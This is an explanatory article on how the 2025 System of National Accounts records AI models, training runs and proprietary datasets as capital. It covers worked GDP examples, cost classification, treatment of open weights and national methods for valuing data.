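# Counting AI Models, Datasets and Training Runs as Capital in Economic Statistics

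## What does it mean to count something as capital?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on trained models and the data behind them, then earn income from both for some time. National accounts, the statistical system governments use to measure gross domestic product (GDP), investment and national wealth, allow two ways of recording that spending. Statisticians can expense it, which means recording it as a running cost of the year, like electricity. Or they can capitalise it, which means recording it as investment in an asset that the firm goes on using, like a factory. The choice changes measured GDP, profits, productivity and national wealth, even though the firm spends the same amount either way.

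The choice follows an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* is the sixth version of this standard, which was first published more than seventy years ago. Since the 1993 edition, successive revisions have reclassified more kinds of intangible spending from current costs to investment.

An AI model consists, for practical purposes, of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what the model does with an input. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts those numbers. The developer feeds a dataset (text, images, computer code and so on) through the model in batches, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors. A large run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. The result is a file that the developer can copy to any number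 of machines and run to produce output for users, which is called inference. Each answer requires some computing, but the developer pays for training first, and the weights do not wear out with use.

### Value added, investment and the capital stock

GDP is the sum of the value added by every producer in a country. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for 30 and the bakery sells bread for 100, adding the two sales would give 130 and count the flour twice. Statisticians therefore subtract intermediate consumption, the goods and services used up in production, from each producer's output. The flour is the bakery's intermediate consumption, so the bakery's value added is 70. The mill's is 30 if it buys nothing, and the total of 100 is what households paid for the bread.

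The bakery's oven, by contrast, will still be in use next year, so its purchase counts as investment, which the accounts call gross fixed capital formation, and statisticians do not subtract it from the bakery's output. The United Nations' draft chapter *Capital account* defines a fixed asset as a produced asset that a producer uses repeatedly or continuously for more than one year. The test is repeated or continuous use rather than physical durability, so coal, which keeps for centuries but can be burned only once, is never a fixed asset. In *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, the economics writer Matthew Klein (2025) gives the American version of the rule, which counts machinery, software, buildings and research as investment, but not electricity, advertising services or manufacturing components.

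Rent counts as a cost. If a bakery leases its oven, the oven is part of the leasing company's capital, not the bakery's, and the rent is intermediate consumption. *Intermediate Consumption (P.2)*, a copy of older European accounting rules, explicitly lists such rent. This matters for AI because many developers rent their computing from cloud companies.

Many assets are never sold. A firm whose own programmers write its payroll system has made an asset for its own use. The accounts treat this own-account investment as if the firm had sold the system to itself, so the system's value counts as both output and investment. Because there is no sale price, statisticians value the asset by adding up the costs of making it. For data, Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list the components as labour, intermediate inputs, the wear on the capital used and, for firms that sell in a market,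 a mark-up for expected profit. The method's main attraction is that it is feasible, but it gives a useless asset and a brilliant one the same value if they cost the same to make.

Investment is a flow of spending in a year. The capital stock is what has accumulated, and statisticians usually estimate it by the perpetual inventory method, adding up past investment and taking away depreciation:

stock this year = investment this year + (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year

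Depreciation here means the fall in an asset's value as it ages. Some of that fall comes from physical decay, but for a file of model weights nearly all of it would come from obsolescence, the arrival of something better.

To compare quantities over time, statisticians also need a deflator, a price index used to remove the effect of price changes from spending. Suppose a lab spends 100 on training in each of two years, and the price of a run of a given quality halves between the first year and the second. Real investment has doubled even though spending is flat. If the deflator misses the fall in price, the figures will show no growth in investment.

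### A training run in the accounts

Suppose a lab sells 150 of AI services to households in a year and spends 100 on a training run, of which 60 goes on rented computing and 40 on salaries. This example leaves out any mark-up and assumes that running the finished model costs nothing, which is false but keeps the arithmetic short.

If statisticians expense the run, the lab's output is its sales, 150. They subtract the 60 of computing as intermediate consumption, which leaves value added of 150 − 60 = 90. They do not subtract salaries, because value added is the income that the lab's workers and owners share. Staff receive 40, and the remaining 50 is profit.

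If statisticians capitalise the run, the lab has produced services worth 150 and an asset valued at the sum of its costs, 100, so output is 250. The rented computing is still intermediate consumption, so value added is 250 − 60 = 190. Staff still receive 40, which leaves 150 for the owners before depreciation.

If the cloud company buys nothing from other firms, the 60 it receives from the lab is all value added. GDP for this two-firm economy is then 90 + 60 = 150 under the first treatment and 190 + 60 = 250 under the second. Measured by spending, GDP consists of 150 of household consumption under the first treatment, and the same consumption plus 100 of investment under the second. Neither treatment counts the rented computing twice within the year, because the lab subtracts the same 60 that the cloud company adds.

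Now suppose the weights lose all their value over four years, at 25 a year starting in the first year, and the lab keeps selling 150 a year without training anything new.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run expensed** | | | |
| Value added | 90 | 150 | 540 |
| Profit | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| **Run capitalised** | | | |
| Value added, gross | 190 | 150 | 640 |
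| Depreciation | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Value added, net | 165 | 125 | 540 |
| Profit after depreciation | 125 | 125 | 500 |

Capitalising changes the timing of profit but leaves the total at 500. The lab that looked barely profitable in year 1 and extremely profitable afterwards now shows a profit of 125 every year. When the United States began capitalising research, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, described the same two steps: removing the spending from operating expenses, then adding the depreciation (BEA 2013).

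Counting the asset as capital raises total gross value added over the four years by 100, and no later entry reverses the increase. The same happens with other capital assets, because GDP counts a machine when someone makes it and then counts the goods it helps to make, without deducting the machine's wear. Net domestic product deducts the wear, so its total over the asset's life is 540 whether or not the asset is counted as capital. Klyuev and Tebrake, in an article for the International Monetary Fund, report that the 2025 SNA gives this net measure more prominence.

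The gap between the gross and net effects of capitalising depends on whether spending is growing. If the lab buys a run for 100 every year, depreciation is also 100 a year from the fourth year on, so capitalising raises the lab's gross value added by 100 and leaves its net value added unchanged. If spending instead doubles each year, from 100 to 800 over four years, depreciation in the fourth year is 375, so capitalising adds 800 to gross value added and 425 to net. During a boom, the choice of treatment therefore affects both measures, but the effect on the net measure fades once spending levels off.

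Shares of income also change. Staff are paid 40 in the first year under either treatment. That is 44 percent of a value added of 90 if statisticians expense the run, but 21 percent of 190 if they capitalise it.

### How the asset boundary moved

Statisticians negotiate what counts as an asset in the national accounts, and the definition has widened with each of the last three editions of the SNA. The 1993 edition added software, mineral exploration, and artistic originals such as films and recordings, according to a course by van de Ven (2022), the lead editor of the latest update. The United States began to capitalise software in its accounts in 1999. In *Measuring Capital and Technology*, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2005) describe how the BEA handled programs that firms wrote for themselves. It took the wages of people in programming occupations and assumed that they spent half their time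 on development and the other half on current production. The economists called this method imprecise but judged it consistent with the theory, since only some of an employee's hours build an asset.

Aspden (2005) recalls that the drafters of the 1993 text almost decided to count research and development (R&D) as an asset too, but changed their minds late, over where the asset boundary would then lie. His account is in *Extending the Asset Boundary to Include Research and Development*, a paper for the experts preparing the next edition. The drafters conceded in the text that research is "inherently investment", but they saw practical difficulties in recording it that way. Statisticians would have to separate research from similar activities such as staff training and market research, identify and classify what it produced, put a meaningful value on the result, and know how fast that value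 declined. So, by convention, the drafters kept all research as intermediate consumption.

Patents earned money for their owners, so the accounts had to include them even under this convention. The 1993 SNA therefore listed "patented entities" as assets that no one had produced. If a firm spent years and a large sum developing a drug, the accounts treated all of that spending as consumed, then added the valuable patent to the balance sheet as though it had not come from the research. Research that a firm kept for its own use never appeared as an asset at all.

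Aspden was reporting for the Canberra II Group, a body of national accountants that recommended capitalising all R&D. The group split over research that governments and universities give away. A minority held that knowledge open to everyone has no owner who controls it, and so does not meet the SNA's definition of an asset. The majority answered that governments also let people use roads for free, and roads are assets. Most members agreed that research into dead languages should not, in principle, count as capital, but they included it anyway because separating it from other research would not be worthwhile.

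The 2008 SNA adopted the change. According to the BEA, it took effect in the United States with the revision of 31 July 2013. The agency added business research spending to GDP, just as the lab's run was added above. GDP already included government research as government consumption, so the agency moved that spending to investment, and GDP rose only by the depreciation on the new assets.

The 2025 edition added data. As Singh (2025) summarises its rules, data are information content that someone produces by observing phenomena and then recording, organising and storing the results in digital form, provided that this brings an economic benefit in production. Data that a producer uses for more than a year are a fixed asset and depreciate like any other. The same edition lists AI systems as a kind of software. The effect of counting data looks modest so far. Using experimental estimates, the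 BEA working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On* finds that including data and databases that firms make for themselves raises average US growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 of a percentage point a year. According to the OECD's *Investment* (2026), comparable figures for many countries will probably not be available before about 2030.

The boundary still excludes much of what firms spend with the future in mind, such as staff training. It also excludes brands, unless one firm sells them to another. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed every recommendation for the 2025 update except the one on marketing assets, which remains on the research agenda, according to a cover note from the United Nations.

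### The argument for counting intangibles

Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel supplied the theory behind much of this widening. Under their test, any use of resources that reduces consumption now in order to raise it later is investment, whether it produces a building, a patent or a trained workforce. The lab's spending easily meets this test, because its engineers and rented chips could have served users this year but instead produced weights that will serve users in later years.

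The three economists derived two versions of the GDP identity from this. In the older one, consumption plus tangible investment equals the income of labour plus the income of tangible capital. Intangibles do not appear, because each year's spending on them cancels against the output it supports. The newer one adds intangible investment to the left side and the income earned by the accumulated intangibles to the right. The firm was already earning that income, but, as in the worked example, expensing hid it because the firm deducted the investment before reporting its earnings.

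Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006), in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, estimated that the official US figures left out as much as $800 billion of business investment a year as of 2003, and a capital stock of more than $3 trillion. Adding the missing items raised measured output in the nonfarm business sector by 12 percent in 2000 to 2003, compared with about 5 percent in the early 1950s. Counting all intangibles lowered labour's share of income from about 70 percent to 60 percent.

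Counting intangibles changed growth rates less than levels. Measured output per hour grew about 11 percent faster between 1995 and 2003 with intangibles included, and the size of the acceleration in productivity after 1995 barely changed. The explanation for the growth did change. Economists attribute growth in output per hour partly to workers having more capital and partly to multifactor productivity, the residual they cannot assign to any input. The residual accounted for 51 percent of growth without intangibles and 35 percent with all of them included, because some of the growth that had looked unexplained was now attributed to intangibles that firms had paid for.

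The $800 billion figure should be treated with care, because much of it comes from items that are far harder to measure than software. The 2005 paper estimated that the executive time firms spent on improving their own organisation was worth $210 billion a year in the late 1990s, with a range from $105 billion to $345 billion. The economists counted about 60 percent of advertising spending as investment, based on evidence that the rest had no effect beyond a year. To turn spending into stocks, they chose annual depreciation rates of 20 percent for research, 33 percent for software and 60 percent for brands, but admitted that little was known about these rates. The choice matters a great deal, because after three years without new spending, a stock of 100 shrinks to 51 at a rate of 20 percent and to 6 at a rate of 60 percent. To adjust for price changes, they used the general price index for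 business output, which they called a placeholder.

The figure also predates the American decision to capitalise research, so part of the gap it measured has since closed. Brookings' *Counting AI* repeats the figure in arguing that national accounts still treat most spending on models and datasets as a running cost. Because of that decision, the claim is probably too broad for the United States, where at least some of the cost of developing a model should already count as research or software. It is more plausible for the money that other firms spend on reorganising their work around AI.

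Accountants have long resisted this approach, arguing that intangible assets are hard to value, hard to separate from the firm that made them and hard to sell. Corrado and colleagues divide this objection into four parts and answer each. First, an asset that a firm makes for itself has no market price to verify, but the same is true of a warehouse built by the firm's own staff, and many intangibles, such as licences and patents, are bought and sold. Second, nobody can inspect a stock of knowledge and see which year's spending survives. This makes depreciation hard to measure, but it does not show that nothing survives. Third, many users can share the same knowledge at once without using it up, so producing one more unit of output requires no more of it. Firms still pay for more knowledge, presumably because it makes production cheaper or the product better. Fourth, rivals may capture some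 of the benefit, which affects who gains from the spending but does not settle whether it was an investment.

This seems right as an account of what belongs in the category, and the 1993 SNA had conceded the same about research. It is less useful to a statistician who has to publish a number. The recorded value of a real asset can be little more than what someone spent on it. Coyle and Poquiz point to a further problem with training data, whose value changes as the models built on it improve, so the value of the input depends on the value of the output.

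Aspden argued that it would be a mistake to demand better statistics for a new asset, such as research, than for those already in the accounts, and that the statistics on research were in fact better than those on some existing assets. Surveys had used a common definition of research for years, and the OECD held results for more than thirty countries. Investment in AI has no such statistical base yet, and the OECD notes that there is still no standard definition of it.

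## How do international rules classify a trained model?

The 2025 SNA treats AI as software, so a trained model that its developer uses for more than a year is a fixed asset in the same class as a payroll program. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a late draft of the edition's chapter on digitalisation, names the class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The drafters encouraged countries to report AI separately within it, as an "of which" item. They recognised that an AI system often contains data and hardware as well as code, but put it under software because software controls the system. A machine with AI built into it is still classified as equipment.

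The draft drew 32 comments from 13 respondents. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation on the Draft 2025*, nobody raised a substantive objection to the way the chapter reflected the agreed recommendations. Some respondents questioned the "of which" item. The drafters had justified it partly by the need to study AI's effect on labour markets, and one respondent asked how a figure for AI assets would help with that. The question is fair because the value of a firm's models reveals little about whose work they change. The editors agreed to rewrite the two sentences concerned, add a phrase on generative AI, and mention AI computing services under cloud computing.

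The United Nations Economic and Social Council adopted the new edition without a vote on 10 June 2025. The published text is a pre-edited version that the United Nations will replace with a final one. *The System of National Accounts (SNA)*, from the United Nations, calls the standard a set of recommendations, so countries have some freedom in how they apply it.

### Why software?

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which coordinates work on the SNA among the international organisations responsible for it, explained the choice in guidance note DZ.7, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. The 2008 SNA did not mention AI, so the group first needed a definition and compared seven already in use. The OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by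 people. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, instead lists technologies such as text mining, computer vision and deep learning.

The group's definition covers computer programs operating "a system capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" that emulates these abilities in humans. It omits autonomy, although the group had noted that AI must function with some degree of it. The definition is very broad, and the draft chapter's list of applications includes translation, fraud detection, face recognition and personalised recommendations as well as generative AI. A national figure for AI based on this definition would combine frontier language models with systems that recommend films on streaming services, so it could not by itself measure investment in frontier models.

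The Working Group then had to place AI among intellectual property products, the SNA's class of produced intangible assets. The 2008 SNA defines these as the result of research, development, investigation or innovation leading to knowledge that developers can sell or use themselves because its use is "restricted by means of legal or other protection". The group thought that AI met the first part of this definition, since people develop it, but that "knowledge" was too narrow. An AI system applies knowledge to perform a task, whereas a blueprint embodies it. The group therefore proposed adding the creation of AI systems to the definition and keeping the condition about restricted use.

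This widening looks unnecessary, because a payroll program also performs a task that a clerk once did, and it counted as an intellectual property product under the old wording. Even so, the IMF's *BPM7 Chapter 16/2025 SNA Chapter 22 Digitalization annotated outline*, a plan for the chapter shared with the new balance of payments manual, included "intelligent systems" in an expanded definition.

The argument for classifying AI as software is that, at the most basic level, it consists of programs or code. As with other software, firms write it in-house, buy it from a vendor or customise a vendor's product, and they sell it alone or inside a device. The group saw an argument for including the hardware, but preferred to leave it out for practical and analytical reasons. It also pointed out that AI already fell within the existing class for software, so the new label makes AI more visible without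 changing what counts as an asset. Making AI visible will still take some work, because the international product classification in use when the group wrote did not contain the term "artificial intelligence", and business surveys would need new questions about it.

Neither DZ.7 nor the draft chapter's section on AI mentions model weights, so their classification has to be inferred. Software is a better fit than data. Data in the SNA are records of observed phenomena, whereas weights are calculated from such records. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, a draft guide for statistical offices, likewise says that analysing data to obtain insights produces something other than data. A weights file is not a program in the everyday sense, since a separate program, often a short one, reads it and does the arithmetic. But the definition of AI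 refers to programs operating a system with certain abilities, and the system has none of those abilities without its weights.

### The costs of one model

DZ.7 applies the usual rule for software that a firm makes for itself, which is to value it at an estimated market price where possible and at the sum of its costs otherwise. Labs rarely sell a frontier model outright, so its value will probably be based on costs, which requires deciding which costs belong to the model.

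Algorithm research is the easiest to classify. The SNA defines research and development as spending on systematic creative work that adds to the stock of knowledge, and on the use of that stock to devise new applications. A better network design or training method clearly qualifies, and it usually serves many later models, so it would make little sense to assign its full cost to one model. The second half of the definition is less clear, because "devising new applications" could describe making any model. If statisticians read it that way, nearly everything a lab does counts as research, and little remains for the software class in which the SNA puts AI.

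Chapter 22 addresses a similar overlap at cloud companies that design their own servers. It allows statisticians to record the design work either as investment in equipment or as research. That seems a sensible precedent for AI, because the choice of class matters less than counting each cost once.

Exploratory runs are small training runs that a lab uses to compare datasets or methods, or to predict how a large run will go. Customers never use the resulting models. The lab keeps the knowledge it gains, so these runs probably belong with research.

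A full-size run that fails is harder to classify. The software class consists of programs, their descriptions and supporting materials, and an abandoned run leaves no program in use. Research, by contrast, is defined by the spending on the work, regardless of the result, and the 2008 SNA allows statisticians to include the cost of unsuccessful research when they value research at cost. A failed run from which the lab learned something could therefore be counted as research. Alternatively, statisticians could treat failures as a normal cost of the model that succeeded, much as a foundry includes spoiled castings in the cost of good ones. Both treatments count the failed run as investment, but research is assumed to lose value more slowly than software. At the rates Corrado, Hulten and Sichel chose, a failed run that cost 100 would still be worth 51 after three years as research, but 30 as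 software.

The final pretraining run, which produces the first full version of the weights from a very large dataset, is the clearest case of AI software. The model's cost includes the run's salaries, electricity and rented computing. Under the United Nations draft, however, a lab that rents dedicated servers on a long-term contract is their economic owner if it bears the operating risk. The servers then count as the lab's own equipment, and the model's cost should include only their wear during the run and a return on the capital they tie up. Adding their full price would count them twice, once as equipment and again as part of the model.

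Post-training adjusts a pretrained model so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or works through long tasks. The computing is again a cost of the software. But labs also pay people to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, and the resulting records seem to meet the SNA's definition of data. Post-training that continues after release could be either an improvement or maintenance. The nearest guidance concerns datasets. The United Nations' *Recording of Data in NA*, the guidance note on which DZ.7 builds, treats spending that adds to an established data asset as new investment because it prolongs the asset's life. By analogy, a substantial update to a model would be investment too, while small repairs would be a current cost. Under the draft chapter, statisticians record no investment if a model merely learns from being used, because the cost is likely to be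 small.

Evaluating a model before release resembles testing any other program, which is part of making it. Developing new ways to test models is research, and a reusable set of test questions may be a separate asset. Monitoring a released model for misuse keeps the service running but produces nothing that lasts, so it looks like a current cost. Neither DZ.7 nor the draft chapter covers these activities, so these classifications rest on analogy with other software.

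The table applies these classifications to an invented model that cost 1,000.

| Cost | Amount | Most natural class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research | 200 | Research and development | SNA definition |
| Exploratory runs | 150 | Research and development | Inference |
| Failed full-size run | 100 | Research, or part of the successful model | Inference |
| Training data | 150 | Data and databases | SNA rule, with a disputed exception |
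| Final pretraining run | 200 | AI software | SNA rule, applied to weights by inference |
| Post-training | 120 | AI software, apart from human ratings | Inference |
| Evaluation before release | 30 | AI software | Inference |
| Monitoring after release | 50 | Current cost | Inference |

Total investment is 950 however statisticians divide it among the classes, but the AI item depends on what they include in it. It is 350 if they count only the final run, post-training and evaluation, and 750 if they also count the exploratory runs, the failed run and the training data. Two countries with identical labs could therefore publish AI figures that differ by a factor of more than two, even if both follow defensible readings of the rules.

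Double counting could also inflate total investment. The Eurostat-IMF task team recommends estimating the value of data from wages and assumed shares of working time, much as the BEA did for software, while research figures usually come from surveys of firms. If an engineer at a lab earns 100, the lab may report the whole salary as research, while the software estimate counts 50 of it and the data estimate counts another 30. The accounts would then show investment of 180 for a salary of 100. Each method is reasonable alone, and the error appears only when someone compares all three.

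Official material from 2026 has mostly been about introducing the new standards. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026), a set of slides, lists generative AI among the digital themes of the update, alongside cloud computing, data and platforms. The IMF's *Update of the sixth edition of the Balance of Payments and International* lists tools including a planning playbook, a timeline tool and a risk assessment tool. These would help a country schedule the change, but not decide how to classify a failed training run.

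### Does the training data belong inside the model?

The Working Group admitted that it would be logical to include the cost of a training dataset in the value of a model. The developer assembles the data for the model, and a firm selling the model would set a price that recovers the expense. But the new SNA also treats data as an asset, so the same spending could easily be counted twice. The group therefore recommended leaving training data out of the value of AI that a firm makes for its own use, and accepted that this would create a discrepancy between models kept in-house and models sold. If a dataset costs 20 and everything else costs 80, a model kept in-house is recorded as 80 of AI, while the same model sold at a price covering its costs is recorded as 100.

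Chapter 22 starts from the same rule but gives a different reason for it, that data could have several uses. As an exception, statisticians who value an AI program by its costs may include data assembled in a database "created solely as a step" in producing that program, provided that nobody can use the database again. An earlier paragraph makes a similar allowance for any intellectual property product developed with data that a firm uses only once.

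The Eurostat-IMF handbook has no such exception. Its task team recommended identifying data separately and excluding its value from other products a firm makes for itself, "regardless of how data dependent the final output is".

During the consultation, a respondent argued that the chapter's general paragraphs on data seemed inconsistent, partly because one of them allowed the value of data to be included in other assets. The editors denied any inconsistency but promised to review the wording. Their United Nations report lists no change to the paragraph containing the AI exception, so the exception is probably still in the adopted edition. Because the exception uses the word "may", a country that follows the stricter handbook would also comply with it.

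The exception probably matters little for large language models. Labs can use the text they have gathered for one model to train the next, so that text does not qualify. Human rankings of one model's answers come closer to single use, but labs could often reuse those too. The exception suits narrower systems better. For example, a factory might photograph its own faulty parts to train an inspection program for one production line, which it later scraps. Recording those photographs as a separate asset would add little.

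The dispute also affects the AI item more than the totals. The draft chapter puts data and databases in the same higher-level class as software, which includes AI. Moving the cost of a dataset from one part of that class to the other doesn't change the class total or GDP, as long as statisticians count the cost once and use the same depreciation rate and price index for both parts.

Licensed data make labs harder to compare. Under the United Nations draft, a non-exclusive right to use a copy of someone else's data for a limited or specific purpose is generally a service, not an asset. If a lab pays a publisher for permission to train one model on its archive, the lab probably acquires no data asset. The fee is an ordinary input to the model, and including it in the model's cost does not count it twice. A lab that builds a comparable archive itself would record a data asset and a lower cost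 for its model. The two labs could therefore report different values for AI even if they spent the same amount on equally good models.

Data that a system consults while it runs are a separate matter. DZ.7 gives the example of an autonomous tractor, which needs a continuous feed of weather and position data. Satellites and weather databases serve many other users, so the Working Group treated payments for the feed as a current cost for the tractor's operator. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot whose operator pays for access to a news archive.

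### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download a model, run it and adapt it. These models fit poorly with the definition of intellectual property products, in both the 2008 wording and the version proposed in DZ.7, because both require the developer's benefit to come from legal or other protection that restricts use. On a literal reading, if a developer publishes its weights without conditions, the model stops counting as its asset on the day of release, although the developer may keep using it exactly as before.

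Many releases are only partial. The licence may forbid some commercial uses, or the developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code to itself. The data and code would still be assets under any reading of the rules, so releasing the weights would remove only some of the developer's assets.

The Canberra II majority compared free research with roads, which offers a precedent for weights that really are free to all. The comparison works well for a model that a public university trains and gives away, because the university's purpose is to provide things for general use. It works less well for a company, which normally has to gain something itself, for instance by selling a hosted version or using improvements that outsiders make. The rule for data in *Recording of Data in NA* offers some support for counting a company's published model, because it depends on whether data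 bring an economic benefit in their owner's productive activities. By that test, a company that still earns income from a published model still has an asset.

This seems the better reading, because it follows the general idea of a fixed asset as something used repeatedly in production and avoids writing off a model that its developer uses every day. But release probably reduces what the developer can earn, because anyone with suitable hardware can now offer the same model. Valuing the model by the sum of its costs cannot capture this loss, since release does not change what the training cost. Statisticians could record a one-off fall in the asset's value on release or assume faster depreciation afterwards. Either would be their own judgement, because the definition does not specify how to treat a model that loses protection but stays in use.

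DZ.7 mentions free software only as an input, noting that AI draws on open-source text, images, tools and code as other software does. A free input adds nothing to the value of an asset measured by summing its costs. If a firm downloads a model that cost 100 to train and spends 5 adapting it, the firm's new asset is worth 5. If a thousand firms download the model and use it unchanged, they record no investment at all. If the developer had instead sold 50 multi-year licences at 4 each, the accounts could show 200 of investment by users, because licences that run for more than a year can count as the buyer's assets. Publishing a model's weights may therefore spread it much more widely while lowering recorded investment.

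Chapter 22 covers a similar gap for free online platforms and includes an extended account that shows the consumption of their services under an alternative treatment. Statisticians could use an account like this to estimate what free models contribute to the firms that run them. They would have to assign a price to these models, probably based on the prices of comparable closed models.

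## How is a proprietary dataset valued?

Firms rarely sell their data, so statisticians usually have to value a dataset by what it cost to produce. In a 2019 Eurostat survey cited by the Eurostat-IMF task team, 15.3 percent of large firms used data analytics, but only 1.3 percent of those firms bought the data. One reason sales are rare is that a dataset gives its owner the biggest advantage when competitors do not have it.

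### What counts as data?

The 2025 SNA separates data from the things they describe. An "observable phenomenon" is a fact or situation whose characteristics someone could record, such as a customer entering a shop at noon. Nobody produces that fact in the economic sense, but the shop produces data if it records the visit with a door sensor, stores the record digitally and uses it to plan staffing. A database is the organised structure that holds such records and lets people retrieve them. Firms usually make or buy the two together, so the SNA combines them in one published item.

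The 2008 edition counted the cost of putting data into a database's format, but not the cost of acquiring the data. Its drafters thought of data as information already present in the phenomena, and they wanted to avoid accidentally capitalising knowledge. If a mapping firm spent 9 million surveying streets and 1 million loading the results into a database, its asset would be valued at 1 million under the 2008 rules and 10 million under the new ones.

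The definition leaves out paper records because they are now a small part of the total and would be a burden to measure. It also leaves out server logs that a firm keeps but never uses, because they bring no economic benefit. Keeping them therefore remains a current cost.

Storing data does not count as using it for the one-year test. A delivery company's traffic readings from this morning are a current input even if the company keeps the file for a decade, whereas its list of customer addresses is an asset.

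For most products, statisticians apply the one-year test by convention. They count all spending by firms on cars as investment and none of their spending on pencils. There is no settled convention for data. OECD guidance from 2010 suggested assuming that half of the spending on creating databases qualified as investment. The task team now recommends counting all the data that firms make for themselves, unless a country has good evidence on the short-lived share. To compensate, it recommends assuming a short service life. The SNA's drafters accepted that this may overstate value added. The approach is probably justified because it makes figures comparable, but it means that the one-year test will have little effect on most published estimates.

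### From wages to an asset value

Info-Europa's *Manual sobre la medición de datos en el Sistema de Cuentas Nacionales* (2026) announced the publication of the task team's handbook in February 2026. In the October 2024 draft, the method starts with a list of occupations whose workers deliberately add value to data. Cashiers create a sales record with every item they scan, but their job is to take payment, and the record would be just as useful if customers scanned their own shopping. The task team therefore leaves cashiers out, but it includes survey interviewers.

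Statisticians then estimate how much of each occupation's time goes into producing data. The default shares run from 64 percent for data entry clerks to 1 percent for car mechanics. In an invented country with three relevant occupations, statisticians would calculate labour costs as follows.

| Occupation | Workers | Average wage | Wage bill (millions) | Share of time | Labour cost of data (millions) |
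|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 | 64% | 25.6 |
| Database designers and administrators | 500 | 80,000 | 40 | 32% | 12.8 |
| Software developers | 4,000 | 100,000 | 400 | 15% | 60.0 |
| Total | | | 480 | | 98.4 |

The developers account for most of the cost even though their share is the lowest, so a small error in their share matters more than a large error in the clerks' share.

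The next step adds overheads and capital costs. By default, statisticians multiply the labour cost by the ratio of total output to employees' pay in the programming and information service industries. In the task team's example, the industries' output is 62,677 and their pay is 25,461, so the multiplier is 2.46. The invented country's data investment is then 98.4 million × 2.46 = 242 million.

Some of this investment may already be counted in the accounts as software or research. Suppose the country's software estimate uses 50 percent of developers' time and its research estimate another 40 percent. Adding 15 percent for data brings the total to 105 percent. If statisticians subtract the whole excess from the data estimate, they remove 20 million of wages, and data investment falls to 193 million. The task team provides no matching time shares for software or research, so each country has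 to decide which estimate to cut.

Statisticians then add net imports of data but leave out domestic sales, because the seller's labour costs are already in the total.

To estimate the stock, they need a service life, and the task team's default is five years. *Estimation of Investment in and Stock of Data and Databases* (Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair, Statistics Canada, 2023) calculates the yearly depreciation rate for software as 1.65 divided by the service life. A five-year life gives a rate of 33 percent. If the invented country keeps investing 193 million a year at constant prices, its stock eventually settles at 193 ÷ 0.33, or 585 million. With a 25-year life, it would settle at about 2.9 billion.

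The last choice is the deflator. Statisticians who deflate by wages alone assume that an hour of work yields no more data than it used to, an assumption the task team rejects. By default, it uses the price index for a similar product, such as software that firms write for themselves. The Australian Bureau of Statistics compared the options for 2006 to 2020, when wages rose steadily and the software index fell by about 40 percent, and settled on a weighted mixture. If spending on data had doubled over those years, real investment would have risen to 3.3 times its starting level when deflated by the software index, but to only 1.3 times when deflated by a wage index that had risen by half.

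### Why do national estimates vary so much?

Canada's revisions to its figures have been the most visible. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada*, released in 2019, put 2018 investment in data, databases and data analysis at C$29 billion to C$40 billion. Data accounted for C$9 billion to C$14 billion of this, and databases for C$8 billion to C$12 billion. The agency had no information on how workers divided their time, so it guessed a low and a high share of working time for each occupation.

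The largest item in the data estimate was customer service representatives, at C$3.6 billion to C$6.0 billion. Statistics Canada assumed that they spent 30 to 50 percent of their time producing data. The task team later listed 3 or 4 percent for contact centre clerks and similar workers. At 4 percent, the item would shrink to about C$0.5 billion. However, the task team's treatment of other costs would raise the estimate. Statistics Canada added 53 percent to labour costs, while the multiplier in the task team's example adds 146 percent.

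Statistics Canada then tried to replace its guesses with evidence from a job-posting website, but the results varied with the jobs employers happened to be advertising. Amegble and colleagues used a larger databank of advertisements. They left out software developers, engineers and researchers to avoid overlap with other assets, adjusted the mark-up to remove short-lived data, and cut the assumed life of data from 25 years to 7. For data and databases in 2018, the change in method alone lowered estimated investment by 33 to 41 percent and the estimated stock by 70 to 75 percent.

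The revised figure for 2021 is C$10.4 billion to C$17.5 billion at 2012 prices, and the range now comes from the mark-up. Finance and construction each account for about 23 percent of the total, and information and cultural industries for less than 3 percent. *Data, Intangible Capital, and Economic Growth in Canada* (Allen, Gu and Macdonald, 2023) separately estimated that investment in data had reached 3.6 percent of GDP by 2019. With Canadian GDP at about C$2.3 trillion, that is more than C$80 billion, or twice the top of the agency's first range. *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025) reports that the agency has since been testing the task team's recommendations.

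The revised Canadian method follows work for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) by Calderón and Rassier. They used machine learning on online job advertisements to estimate the share of each occupation's work that involves data, then multiplied it by wages, employment and a mark-up, as in the example above. OECD economists later extended the approach to Britain and Canada. In the United States and Britain, most occupations scored below 15 out of 100 for data intensity, and the results were fairly stable from 2012 to 2020. The BEA's own experimental estimates imply the small addition to US growth reported earlier.

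Job advertisements show what employers want, but choosing the search terms still requires judgement. Statistics Canada's list included "data entry" and "data cleaning", but also "bookkeeping", "budgeting" and "wellhead plumbers". The task team warns that slight changes to such a list can considerably alter the selected occupations and the final estimate.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office instead calculated each occupation's share from its skills. It identified 80 data-related skills among nearly 14,000 in a European database of occupations, then counted essential skills twice and optional skills once. A data entry clerk has 6 essential skills, 3 of them data-related, and 12 optional skills, 8 of them data-related. The share is therefore (2 × 3 + 8) ÷ (2 × 6 + 12), or 58 percent. The office found 641 data-producing occupations, from data engineers at 77 percent to specialised sellers at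 0.4 percent. Anyone can reproduce this calculation, but a count of skills is a poor measure of hours, since a skill used once a year can count as much as one used for hours every day.

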